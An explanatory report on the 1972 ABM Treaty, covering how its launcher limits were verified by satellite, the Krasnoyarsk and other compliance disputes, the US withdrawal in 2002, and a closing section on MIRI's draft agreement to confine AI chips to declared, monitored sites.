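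On September 28, 1975, the day the system became fully operational, the House Appropriations Committee recommended shutting it down. The Senate agreed to close it about 48 days later, within roughly a week of consenting to the protocol on November 10. The House had not provided for a transition, so the Senate added $19 million for one. Ford signed the spending bill on February 9, 1976, and the Army formally ended the missile defense mission the next day. The site had operated for about ten months and had been fully operational for at most 135 days.

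The Historic American Engineering Record's *Phase-Out / Abandonment of the SRMSC* gives several reasons members of Congress had for closing the Grand Forks site, officially the Stanley R. Mickelsen Safeguard Complex (SRMSC). The system was expensive to run and had worked only in tests. Soviet missiles were also about to carry several warheads each. If each carried four, 25 missiles could use up all 100 interceptors at Grand Forks, even if every interceptor hit its target. The treaty kept the Army from adding more interceptors, so the defense was too small to justify its running costs.

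Supporters objected that Congress was scrapping a system the country had already paid for, in the "fuzzy hope" that Soviet restraint would make it unnecessary. The closure also hurt nearby towns. Langdon lost 45 percent of its population and about half of its schoolchildren, and other towns were left with debts from expanding services during the construction boom.

The protocol entered into force on May 24, 1976, more than three months after the mission ended. By then the United States was not using its right to one working ABM site, while the Soviet Union kept its system at Moscow. Congress spared the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, which the Army modified to warn of attacks earlier and assess them better, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977). The Air Force later took over the radar, which is still in service as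 Cavalier Space Force Station, as *Epilogue* (2026) notes.

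## How the limits were checked from orbit

To know whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the treaty, American analysts had to count the launchers around Moscow and check that the Soviets were not building another system elsewhere in the world's largest country. They did both without visiting, because the treaty gave neither side the right to send inspectors. It also did not require either side to report how many launchers it had.

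### Three promises in place of inspections

Under the first paragraph of Article XII (text published by the Federation of American Scientists), each country would use its own "national technical means" to check the other's compliance, in keeping with international law. The treaty does not define this phrase or mention satellites, but photographic satellites were the most important means. Others included receivers that picked up telemetry, the data a missile transmits to its engineers during a test flight.

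In the second paragraph of the ABM Treaty's Article XII, each country promised not to interfere with the other's means of checking compliance, so neither could jam or blind a satellite photographing its missile sites.

The third paragraph bans "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", but exempts construction and assembly practices already in use. If the Soviets already assembled interceptors indoors, they could continue, but they could not start covering launch sites to hide them from satellites. Because the exemption let production stay out of sight, satellites could not count the interceptors in a factory. They could count launchers, which is one reason the launcher limit was easier to check than the interceptor limit.

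Article XIII allowed each government to offer information "on a voluntary basis" through the Standing Consultative Commission. Because neither had to, an American count of Soviet launchers depended on American photographs and the judgment of the people who studied them.

### Counting the launchers around Moscow

In 1983 CIA photo interpreters wrote a secret survey of Soviet missile defenses, which the agency later declassified in part. They reported that Soviet crews had started eight launch complexes in 1962 and abandoned four of them by 1966. The other four held the system's 64 above-ground Galosh launchers until mid-1979. (Each complex equals two of the sites in the agency's 1968 memorandum.)

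Crews then dismantled half the launchers at each complex, and nothing replaced them for about a year. In late December 1980 the interpreters saw the first of a new kind of launcher, an underground silo, at site C02 near Pushkino, north of Moscow. By 1983 they had found 68 silos under construction at six sites.

| Date | Old launchers standing | Silos under construction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1979 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
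| End of 1979 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| October 1982 | 32 | 56 | 88 |
| 1983 | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The silo figure for October 1982 comes from a map in an American intelligence estimate. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, has described the map site by site.

The 68 silos and 32 old launchers in 1983 add up to exactly the treaty's limit of 100, but the CIA's official count was 96. Article II includes launchers "under construction" but does not define when a silo being dug becomes a launcher. The interpreters followed each silo through stages of construction, including the installation of the door rails and then the door, and judged that 64 of the 68 had come far enough to count. The other four were at B06, a former air-defense base northeast of Moscow where crews had only recently started work.

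With all 64 old launchers standing, the Soviet Union could have started only 36 silos before reaching the limit. Removing 32 launchers first made room for 68 silos, the number that crews had started by 1983. Soviet planners may have had other reasons to retire old equipment, but the match suggests that they were working to the same limit the Americans were checking.

C02 had 12 silos in two rows, plus a structure that looked somewhat like a thirteenth. If it was a silo, the total would reach 101, one over the treaty's limit, once the four at B06 were far enough along to count. The interpreters concluded that it was probably not a launcher, because it stood apart from the two rows and they had seen no significant digging there, so the hole was unlikely to be deep enough for a missile. Their conclusion was reasonable but uncertain, since no American had seen the structure from the ground.

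### What the pictures allowed analysts to predict

The CIA thought that 52 of the silos were for a new short-range interceptor, the SH-08, and that 16 were for a version of Galosh. No silo was operational yet, so the interpreters could not wait to see which missile went into which hole. They relied on three clues:

- The silos assigned to the SH-08 were 10 to 25 nautical miles from the center of Moscow, a suitable distance for a weapon that intercepts close to its target. Those assigned to Galosh were about 45 nautical miles out, beside existing Galosh launchers.
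- At Sary-Shagan, the Soviet test range in Kazakhstan, the SH-08 silos were about 50 meters apart and the Galosh silos at least 100. The spacing around Moscow followed the same pattern.
- The older radars at the outer sites could not guide an interceptor that accelerated as fast as the SH-08.

The agency said the match was strongly indicated but not "absolutely established". The uncertainty did not matter for the treaty, because every launcher counted as one regardless of which missile it held.

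The most impressive inference concerned B16, another air-defense base. In April 1982 it still had working anti-aircraft missiles, though crews were already moving the fence. By July all the missile equipment was gone and crews were leveling the ground. They then put up a security building identical in size and appearance to those at the new silo sites, followed by two large support buildings of a familiar design. The new fence also matched those at the other sites. Its large panels blocked the view from the road but not from above, and they helped the interpreters recognize the site.

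The latest pictures showed no silos at B16, but the interpreters expected some. The 64 silos already counted, the four early ones at B06 and the 32 old launchers would together use up the whole allowance of 100. They wrote that the Soviets would have to remove some Galosh launchers elsewhere before digging at B16 "to avoid violations of the ABM treaty". If later photographs showed silos at B16 while all the old launchers still stood, the Soviet Union would be over the limit.

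The October 1982 estimate was right to label B16 a probable new ABM complex. According to Podvig, B16 is the base at Lytkarino. Commercial satellite images later showed a site there for 16 short-range interceptors. A site of that size would have required the Soviets to remove at least 16 old launchers, half of those remaining.

### How long it took to find a site and identify it

The photographic coverage had gaps. At B31, another converted air-defense base, the interpreters saw no construction in October 1980. They first identified silos there in late February 1981, so work could have gone unnoticed for up to four months. Construction at B06 probably began in late 1982, and they noticed it in January 1983, when four silos were already recognizable. Photographic satellites need daylight and clear skies, so gaps of a few months over a Russian winter are not surprising.

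The large radar near Pushkino took much longer to identify. The interpreters could see by May 1978 that workers were clearing ground, but they could not tell what the building was for until July 1980, 26 months later. By then they could make out a large transformer yard to its west and a water treatment plant to its south. The building's shape became a better clue as it rose. It was a pyramid with its top cut off, about 150 meters square at the base, with a radar on each of its four sloping faces. Unlike an early-warning radar on the border, it covered every direction, and it stood about 47 kilometers north of Moscow, where a radar directing the city's interceptors would be useful.

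Analysts can detect a construction site from a change on the ground, but they can identify its purpose only once the structure is far enough along to show distinctive features and they have something to compare it with. Interpreters identified the silos quickly because they had seen similar ones at the test range and around Moscow, but Pushkino was a new design.

The United States could tolerate these delays because construction was so slow that it still had years to respond before the new system could work. None of the 68 silos was operational in 1983, more than two years after the first one appeared. The Pushkino radar was still unfinished three years after the CIA had identified it.

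A 26-month delay would be more serious for a radar in a forbidden place, because the builder would have spent much of the money before anyone could object. The same 1983 survey covers the disputed Krasnoyarsk radar, which it calls Abalakovo, after a nearby town. The CIA's interpreters could measure the 840 meters between its transmitter and receiver, and they classed it as an early-warning radar although it stood deep inside the country.

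Analysts also had to confirm that no launch sites were being built elsewhere. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Moscow ABM Launch Complex E12* (1968) is a two-page brief on a location where Americans had expected another Galosh complex. The interpreters found no evidence that construction of the complex had ever started, and noted that workers had finished only two of the three apartment blocks begun there in 1965. Housing is a useful clue because launch crews need somewhere to live. The interpreters relied on small-scale photographs, so they could not rule out every minor change, but a 16-launcher complex would have been hard to miss.

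Analysts knew where to look at E12. They also knew where to look around Moscow in the 1980s, because Soviet crews put every new silo site except C02 at an existing air-defense or ABM base. They had no such list of likely places for the rest of the country. The ban on nationwide defense was checkable mainly because a real defense would have needed large radars and many launchers, which would have given analysts many chances to discover it.

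### Why satellites were enough

Several features of missile defenses, and of the rules the negotiators wrote for them, made this kind of checking possible:

- ABM launchers and radars stayed where they were, so a launcher that analysts photographed in October would be in the same place in February, and they would not count it twice.
- The installations were large, and so were the traces of building them. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, give figures for an American Minuteman missile silo, about 80 feet deep and 25 feet across. Digging one produced some 40,000 cubic feet of earth, which left a noticeable pile beside the hole.
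- Construction took years, so a gap of several months in the photographs did little harm.
- Launchers had essentially one purpose. A silo beside 11 others in a guarded compound near Moscow was not going to be a warehouse. Radars were less clear-cut.
- The treaty limited things that analysts could count one by one. They did not have to estimate how well the Moscow system would perform in a war in order to say that it had 96 launchers.
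- Location alone could settle a case, because any ABM launcher outside the permitted area and the test ranges was a violation.

The last of these was the negotiators' choice rather than a property of the technology. Because the treaty limited where launchers could be, one photograph of a launcher in the wrong place could be enough for the Americans to allege a violation. If it had limited only the number of launchers, they would first have needed a complete count across the whole Soviet Union.

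### Telling military uses apart and protecting secrets

Satellites have not been enough to check limits on every kind of weapon. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain the differences with two variables, based on a comparison of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, from machine guns to cyber weapons.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the military and civilian versions look like, how they are developed, where they are located, and how quickly a civilian version could become a military one. When distinguishability is low, a state needs closer access to be sure the other side is complying.

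Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. The higher it is, the more an inspector might learn beyond what they came to check. An inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships, for example, can also study every other vessel there. High integration therefore makes states less willing to grant close access.

The two variables give four combinations:

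| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement, as with silo-based ICBMs | States rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections, as with warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections but can accept them, as with nuclear fuel production | States need intrusive inspections and refuse them, as with cyber weapons |

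Long-range rockets moved from the bottom left of this table to the top left within a decade, as military missiles and space rockets became easier to distinguish. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. The Americans wanted inspectors to tell them apart, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centers. American satellites had also improved, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

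The appendix to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats ABM systems as part of air defense. It classes them as easy to distinguish from civilian technology, because interceptors have no close civilian counterpart and military radars are built to a much higher standard than those at airports. But air defenses stand beside almost every other kind of military force, so an inspector sent to look at one could learn a great deal about the rest. Satellites avoided that problem. On this account, the superpowers did without inspectors both because satellites showed them enough and because visits would have revealed too much.

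The explanation fits the ABM Treaty, but the treaty is a weaker test of it than it first appears. If ABM systems are considered separately from ordinary air defense, they were specialized weapons with very few uses, and the theory would also predict an agreement on those. The case therefore supports the claim about distinguishability more than the claim about integration.

Vaynman and Volpe also find little sign in the negotiating record that either side worried about distinguishing ABM systems from civilian radars, but the American proposal of July 1971 to limit powerful non-ABM radars shows some concern. It was harder to distinguish one military use from another, a problem their variable does not capture. Early-warning and missile-defense radars are both military, but only missile-defense radars were subject to the treaty's site limits.

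The same appendix includes a quick coding of technologies that the study leaves out because they are not weapons in themselves. In it, both semiconductors and high-performance computers are coded as widely used and hard to sort into military and civilian, the least promising combination. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) puts the computing clusters used for frontier AI somewhere between silos and biotechnology, because a cluster is a visible industrial installation whose work could be commercial or military. A cap on all large AI data centers would require telling them from other large buildings, but not separating military from civilian ones. Any limit on particular uses would again require telling military work from civilian work.

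### Proposals to rely on satellites again

Later nuclear treaties added inspectors. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries made eighteen visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The visits stopped in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that in September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for another year without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no American response to the offer. Its expiry also ended a promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites, the same promise as in Article XII, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life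 without the New START treaty*.

Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, had published a plan for this situation three months earlier. They propose keeping New START's limits and checking them by satellite, with no inspectors. The two countries would again exchange data on their weapons and promise not to interfere with satellites. Each would also help the other see its weapons from orbit, which the ABM Treaty never required. Morić and Korda call this "cooperative technical means". One country would choose a missile silo and name a time, and the other would open the silo's door as a satellite passed overhead. Submarines in port would open their missile hatches in the same way, and mobile launchers and bombers could carry markings readable from space.

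The extra help is necessary because New START's limits were harder to verify than the ABM Treaty's. An ABM launcher counted whether or not it held an interceptor. New START distinguished launchers that contained missiles from empty ones and also limited warheads, which sit out of sight on top of the missiles. Morić and Korda suggest either assigning each type of missile a fixed number of warheads or uncovering the warheads while a satellite passes overhead. They accept that a satellite could not tell a real warhead from a decoy, so a display would establish only the maximum number of real warheads.

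Satellite images may not show whether a submarine's missile tubes are loaded, even when the tubes are open. In one commercial image with a resolution of about 30 centimeters, five bumps are visible in a submarine's open tubes, but they could be missile canisters or protective water seals. Government satellites can capture finer detail. Outside analysts concluded from an image President Donald Trump posted online in 2019 that American ones could resolve details of 10 centimeters or smaller. However, a government can publish commercial images as evidence without revealing what its own satellites can do.

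Some of the evidence for the plan is strong. Within two months in 2021, several teams of private analysts used satellite images to disclose hundreds of new missile silos in northern China. Morić and Korda also cite a January 2025 assessment in which the American government found "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above New START's limits, although inspections had long since ended. This evidence is weaker because the absence of violations does not show that analysts would have caught one, and because they could still draw on what inspectors had learned in earlier years.

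In a paper for the Atlantic Council, Albertson (2026) argues that a new treaty should concentrate on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits. His case is strongest for warheads, which satellites can count only if the owner displays them. It is weaker for fixed launchers, because American analysts counted those around Moscow for years with no Soviet help beyond the promises in Article XII.

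## Compliance disputes and the end of the treaty

Even the treaty's harshest critics mostly accepted the American count of launchers around Moscow. In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, President Ronald Reagan (1987) accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty but acknowledged that its modernization of the Moscow system appeared to be legal. Critics worried more about equipment with more than one use, such as air-defense missiles that might also be able to stop nuclear warheads and radars that warn of an attack but might also help direct interceptors.

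American analysts feared that the Soviet Union could assemble a nationwide missile defense from parts that were each legal, or nearly so. It had thousands of air-defense missiles and a growing network of large radars. If Soviet engineers secretly improved the missiles and linked them to the radars, they could defend the whole country while analysts still counted no more than 100 launchers around Moscow.

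American officials conceded that satellites could not settle whether a radar was for missile defense or early warning. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which Reagan approved in 1988 and which is published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, gave instructions to a delegation about to review the treaty with the Soviets. If the Soviets proposed sorting radars into types by their technical features, the delegates were to reply that comparing features seen from orbit "will provide only ambiguous conclusions" about a radar's purpose.

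### The missile sites near Tallinn

Even before the treaty, the United States had trouble determining what a Soviet launch site was for. On July 18, 1964, an Air Force plane caught a film capsule that a reconnaissance satellite had dropped by parachute. The film showed two launch sites of an unfamiliar design, one near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia and the other near Cherepovets in Russia. An alert went out four days later, according to Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain*. Analysts could see that the Tallinn site would have five batteries with six launch positions each, but they could not tell its purpose because it had no missiles or radars yet.

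The answer mattered because the Soviets later built the system at more than 100 locations, with 18 to 30 launchers at each. That made at least 1,800 launchers, compared with 64 around Moscow. If only one in 20 of the missiles could stop a warhead, the system could stop 90 warheads.

By November 1965 the intelligence agencies openly disagreed about the system. The CIA thought it had little or no ability to stop ballistic missiles, while the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Army and the Air Force thought stopping them was probably its main purpose. The CIA noted that the radars at the sites were mechanically steered and resembled those of older air-defense systems. It argued that the missiles would need help from the big phased-array radars near Moscow, and that many of the sites were too far away to get it. The military agencies replied that a site's own radar might be good enough to defend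 a small area around it.

In February 1966, CIA analysts saw a photograph of what looked like one of the system's missiles at a test range, with three boosters and no wings. Such a missile would be very fast and suited to flying above the atmosphere, which suggested that the system was meant for missile defense. In 1967 the agency decided that the missile did have wings, and that the viewing angle and a shadow had misled the analysts. Wings are useful only in air, so the missile's main targets were probably aircraft. The CIA also noted that no site had facilities for storing nuclear weapons, which most analysts thought a Soviet ABM system would need.

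The head of Air Force intelligence still believed the missiles could probably defend large areas, even without the phased-array radars. The Navy thought they had almost no value against ballistic missiles. A CIA officer wrote in an internal memo that each service's view matched its interests. The Army would run any American ABM system, so a Soviet one strengthened its case for one. The Air Force had to get its missiles past Soviet defenses and stood to gain the new Minuteman III, which carried several warheads. The Navy's submarines could fire from directions the Soviet system did not face. The CIA was a party to the dispute, but its officer's explanation is plausible because all the agencies were looking at much the same evidence.

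The last formal dissent ended in 1971, seven years after the first photographs. The missile, known in the West as the SA-5, could not intercept ballistic missiles. It later went to several other countries, and some of the missiles came under NATO control when Germany reunified in 1990.

By then, uncertainty about the Tallinn system had already been expensive. Manteuffel argues that its discovery won over American officials who had been reluctant to put multiple warheads on missiles. The government decided to adopt multiple warheads in November 1964, a few weeks before an intelligence estimate called any judgment about the system's role "premature". The Minuteman III program alone cost about $12 billion, when the annual defense budget was around $51 billion. The Moscow system also influenced the decision, so Tallinn does not account for all of the cost.

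The Tallinn system predated the treaty, so it broke no agreement, but it explains why the treaty banned giving air-defense missiles an ABM role or testing them for one.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

Around 1979, the Soviet Union began building a large phased-array radar near Abalakovo, in the Krasnoyarsk region of Siberia. American officials first raised the issue with the Soviet government in July 1983. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the country's edge and face outward. This one was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced northeast across about 4,600 kilometers of Soviet territory.

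The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere, so the dispute turned on what the radar was for. The Americans had several reasons to doubt the Soviet explanation:

- The antenna's angle was best for watching the horizon, where incoming missiles first appear, rather than for following satellites high overhead.
- The radar would rarely see satellites in medium or high orbits, and other Soviet radars were better placed to track them.
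- It could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit from existing launch sites or as they landed. Nor could it see the first orbit of satellites from Vandenberg, the American base in California.
- It closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars. The 1983 CIA survey grouped it with three others that were alike in most visible respects apart from the height of their transmitters.
- It filled a gap in Soviet warning coverage toward the northeast.

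At least one Soviet official privately agreed. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party leadership, wrote in a note dated December 24, 1986, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He added that the Americans disputed the "numerous explanations" they had received about space. George Washington University has published the note.

On September 5, 1987, the Soviets let a group from the U.S. Congress visit the site. Reagan reported that nothing the visitors saw changed the American assessment. In October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. The Americans had trouble confirming this because the remaining work was indoors.

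In July 1988 the Soviets offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Such a promise would have restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's program to develop missile defenses, including weapons in space. An internal Soviet paper in the George Washington University documents had described a similar trade as a "last resort". Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze also suggested turning the site into an international space center.

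The Soviets complained in turn that the United States was violating the treaty by modernizing its early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The treaty barred new early-warning radars abroad but did not specify whether this covered a new radar at an old site. American delegates had orders to refuse any trade of Krasnoyarsk for those two stations. They also demanded that the Soviets demolish the transmitter and receiver buildings at Krasnoyarsk and blow up their foundations.

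At the treaty review in Geneva in August 1988, the Soviets still would not agree to these terms. The United States declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar was gone, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported. Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons, and in September 1989 he wrote to President George H. W. Bush that his government would take the radar down without conditions. That month Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar whose builders had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019).

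On October 23, Shevardnadze publicly admitted to the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He said the leadership had taken some time to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled it. Katayev had recorded the violation in his note almost three years earlier, which weakens that excuse, though the note does not show who read it. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that dismantling had begun by late May 1990.

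Shevardnadze's account of the radar's purpose is more convincing. The Soviet northeast is remote and cold, so an inland site would have been much easier to build and supply. Russia has since built a newer early-warning radar at Yeniseysk, in the same region as the disputed one, which *Early warning*, a survey of Russian warning systems, lists as operational in 2026. Still, a radar that can track many incoming warheads could also help a missile defense, whatever its builders intended.

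The Americans won this argument largely because the treaty had a rule about location. They had to show only that the radar was for early warning and in the wrong place, not that it was part of an ABM system. The exception for space tracking made even that harder to show, because it let the Soviets claim that the radar had a legal purpose.

### Radar parts at Gomel

In his December 1987 report, Reagan added the charge that the Soviets had moved parts of two smaller radars, which the Americans called Flat Twin and Pawn Shop, from the Sary-Shagan test range to an electronics plant at Gomel, in what is now Belarus. American officials said they had seen both types take part in ABM tests. The two governments had agreed in 1978 that neither could deploy a radar of a type used in such tests outside its permitted ABM area and test ranges, even for another purpose.

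The Soviets denied the violation and invited Americans to look, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). An American team photographed equipment near Moscow and at Gomel, finishing on December 23. The radars at Gomel were not working, but workers had built a base for Flat Twin's pedestal. The United States argued that this was the start of deployment and demanded that the Soviets cut up or crush all the parts, including the base. A year after making the charge, Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had not corrected the violations in his previous report, according to the Reagan Library (1988).

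The few radar parts at the Gomel factory were no military threat, but they were worrying as a sign of what smaller radars might make possible. Reagan also accused the Soviets of developing ABM components that they could deploy at a new site "in months rather than years", which would have removed the warning that slow construction gave. Smaller radars were also hard to keep track of. American officials repeatedly asked what had happened to a third Pawn Shop radar and never got an answer that satisfied them.

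### What the Standing Consultative Commission settled

Supporters of the treaty could defend it without defending the Krasnoyarsk radar. Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty, and Robert McNamara both criticized the Soviet government in print for the radar. Supporters could also point out that the Americans had found it years before it could have worked, and that the Soviets never finished it. One radar could not defend a country without interceptors, and Reagan's list of concerns included nothing about ABM launchers outside the permitted area. American negotiators had told the Soviets in 1985 that a country could not build a forbidden nationwide defense without also breaking one of the treaty's more specific rules, so analysts looking for such a defense would have had more to find than one disputed radar.

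Supporters could also point to the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed complaints in private. The governments set it up in December 1972, and it normally met twice a year. It had no judges and could not give either side orders, but officials could ask about a suspicious activity, offer an explanation, or agree on how to dismantle equipment.

In February 1978 the State Department sent the Senate a summary of the main complaints against the Soviet Union and what had come of them. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) went through the same list and found the answers too generous. These are the main disputes over the ABM Treaty:

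| Complaint | Critics' argument | State Department's answer |
|---|---|---|
| An SA-5 air-defense radar may have tracked ballistic missiles during tests | The Soviets had run more than a dozen tests before the Americans objected, enough to learn what they needed | The activity stopped soon after the objection |
| Crews could put up new ABM radars at Sary-Shagan quickly | The radars might be mobile and easy to hide | They took too long to install to count as mobile |
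| A new ABM radar appeared on the Kamchatka Peninsula in 1975 | Kamchatka was not on the American list of test ranges | An older radar was already there in 1972, so it could count as an existing range |
| Test launchers that the Soviets had reported as dismantled were still standing | The Soviet report was false | The launchers were out of use and had no strategic importance |
| Something had possibly blinded American satellites in 1975 | The light was far too strong for a fire and may have come from lasers | Broken gas pipelines had caught fire |

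The answer about test launchers is strong, because a few disabled launchers could not affect the military balance. The SA-5 case is more troubling. The rule against testing air-defense equipment for an ABM role gave the Americans specific grounds to object, and their objection seems to have worked, but the Soviets could keep whatever they had already learned. The Kamchatka dispute came partly from careless diplomacy. Before the signing, the United States had given the Soviets a list of test ranges, which the Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected.

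In an introduction to the treaty that the Federation of American Scientists has republished, the American government wrote that in every case the United States had raised in the commission, the Soviets had stopped what they were doing or "additional information has allayed U.S. concern." But a presidential advisory committee accused the Soviet Union of "material breaches" of half of the 26 arms agreements it had joined, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*.

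The two verdicts differ partly because the government asked whether each problem had ended, while the critics asked whether the Soviets had broken a rule at all. The Heritage Foundation argued that even minor breaches showed how Moscow treated its promises. The favorable summary is fair for the 1970s, but it omits Krasnoyarsk even though it mentions a 1993 review of the treaty. Strictly speaking, the activity at Krasnoyarsk also ceased, but only after six years of denials and a halt to construction that the Americans could not confirm.

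Krasnoyarsk also showed the commission's limits. Gorbachev gave up the radar because it was blocking another agreement he wanted. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted that the breach had helped supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, who argued that Soviet violations left the United States no choice but to build its own defenses. By 1988 Washington was trying to skip the commission's second meeting of the year. After the Soviet Union broke up, the commission spent many sessions on which of the new states would inherit the treaty and how to separate ABM systems from other missile defenses, the problem that Tallinn had raised 30 years earlier.

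### Why the United States left

Under Article XV, either country could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. Reagan tried to get around some of the treaty's limits without withdrawing. His administration's lawyers argued that the treaty allowed development of space-based defenses, but several of its negotiators rejected that interpretation. Bill Clinton's administration returned to the stricter reading.

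President George W. Bush's administration said openly that its missile defense plans would break the treaty, as Burr wrote in November 2001. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, complained that the treaty was "so restrictive" that using anything not based on the ground for missile defense would violate it. The administration wanted protection against missiles that Iraq or North Korea might build, and considered the treaty a relic of the Cold War. Russian President Vladimir Putin still saw it as a source of stability.

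The plans included five interceptor silos at Fort Greely in Alaska, far from Grand Forks and Washington. Five was below the limit of 100, but the treaty did not allow even one operational silo there. The Pentagon called Fort Greely a test site, but it also seemed to want the interceptors ready for use in an emergency. Moving them to Grand Forks would not have solved the problem, because Article I banned any defense of the whole country, however few interceptors it had.

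Bush gave Russia and three other former Soviet republics formal notice of withdrawal on December 13, 2001. The United States left the treaty on June 13, 2002, and broke ground in Alaska a few days later, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The administration left because it wanted defenses that the treaty prohibited. It did not claim that it had lost the ability to count Russian launchers, and the Soviets had torn down the Krasnoyarsk radar years earlier. The earlier disputes had weakened support for the treaty among conservatives, but better verification would not have made the Alaska site legal.

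As of late 2026, the United States is working on a much larger missile defense called Golden Dome. Its first phase, due by 2028, is meant to deter a strike on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation", according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

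## The case for confining frontier AI to declared sites

The ABM Treaty held back missile defenses by limiting where they could be deployed. Several proposals for AI would also control where the equipment is located, but most of their supporters want this so that inspectors can check whether developers are training dangerous models. They want to stop such training, and they think inspectors can't detect it without knowing where the chips are.

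The most detailed plan is a draft international agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI and wants governments to halt its development. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into declared sites and monitor how they are used there.

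### Why advocates want to know where the chips are

MIRI's researchers worry about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. They think nobody knows how to control such a system, so one built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. They also think nobody can tell how close developers are to building one. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) compares further progress to driving toward a cliff in fog.

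The researchers would prefer to ban training runs that produce dangerous abilities, but developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits the compute in each run, which is easier to define and measure.

Enforcing that limit requires chip-use verification, which means checking what kind of work chips are doing. The same chip can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Its location reveals little about which it is doing, whereas an ABM launcher's location could be enough to show that it was illegal. Future chips might be able to report their activity to a foreign government in a way their owner could not fake, but the researchers think these are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need physical access to the chips, so they would need to know where to find them.

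Some critics say tracking down existing chips is a waste of effort because new production will soon dwarf them. MIRI's researchers answer that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are right if the hidden chips can work together. Ten thousand hidden H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days whether the world had one million monitored chips or 100 million.

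Scher also argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its builders too. A government that accepted this would lose nothing by agreeing not to build one. But the argument would persuade only leaders who already share MIRI's view of the danger, because those who expected to control their own system would be giving up an enormous advantage.

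### What the MIRI draft would require

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the draft's limits on training. The draft bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, because many existing models already took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run on 10,000 hidden chips would use about 35 times the 10^24 FLOP limit.

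A separate rule requires any "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared site. The November draft defined this as a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together on a job over a network, or if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is well above home internet speeds. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would count as a covered cluster, because together they have 24 H100s.

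The researchers chose 16 partly because of how long a small cluster would need to break the training limits. They assumed a number format in which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and that the chips achieve half of that speed:

16 chips × 2 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where approval is required, and two years to reach the banned level. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to own a covered cluster by accident.

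This reasoning depends on the draft's ban on research into better training methods. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22, and 16 chips could train it in nine days. The ban is meant to stop that progress, but Scher calls verifying the ban one of the plan's weak points.

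### Who would move the chips and who would check

Owners of large data centers would keep them where they are, but would have to declare each site and accept monitoring to show that their chips were switched off or doing permitted work, such as running older models. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them over a network, as cloud computing customers already do.

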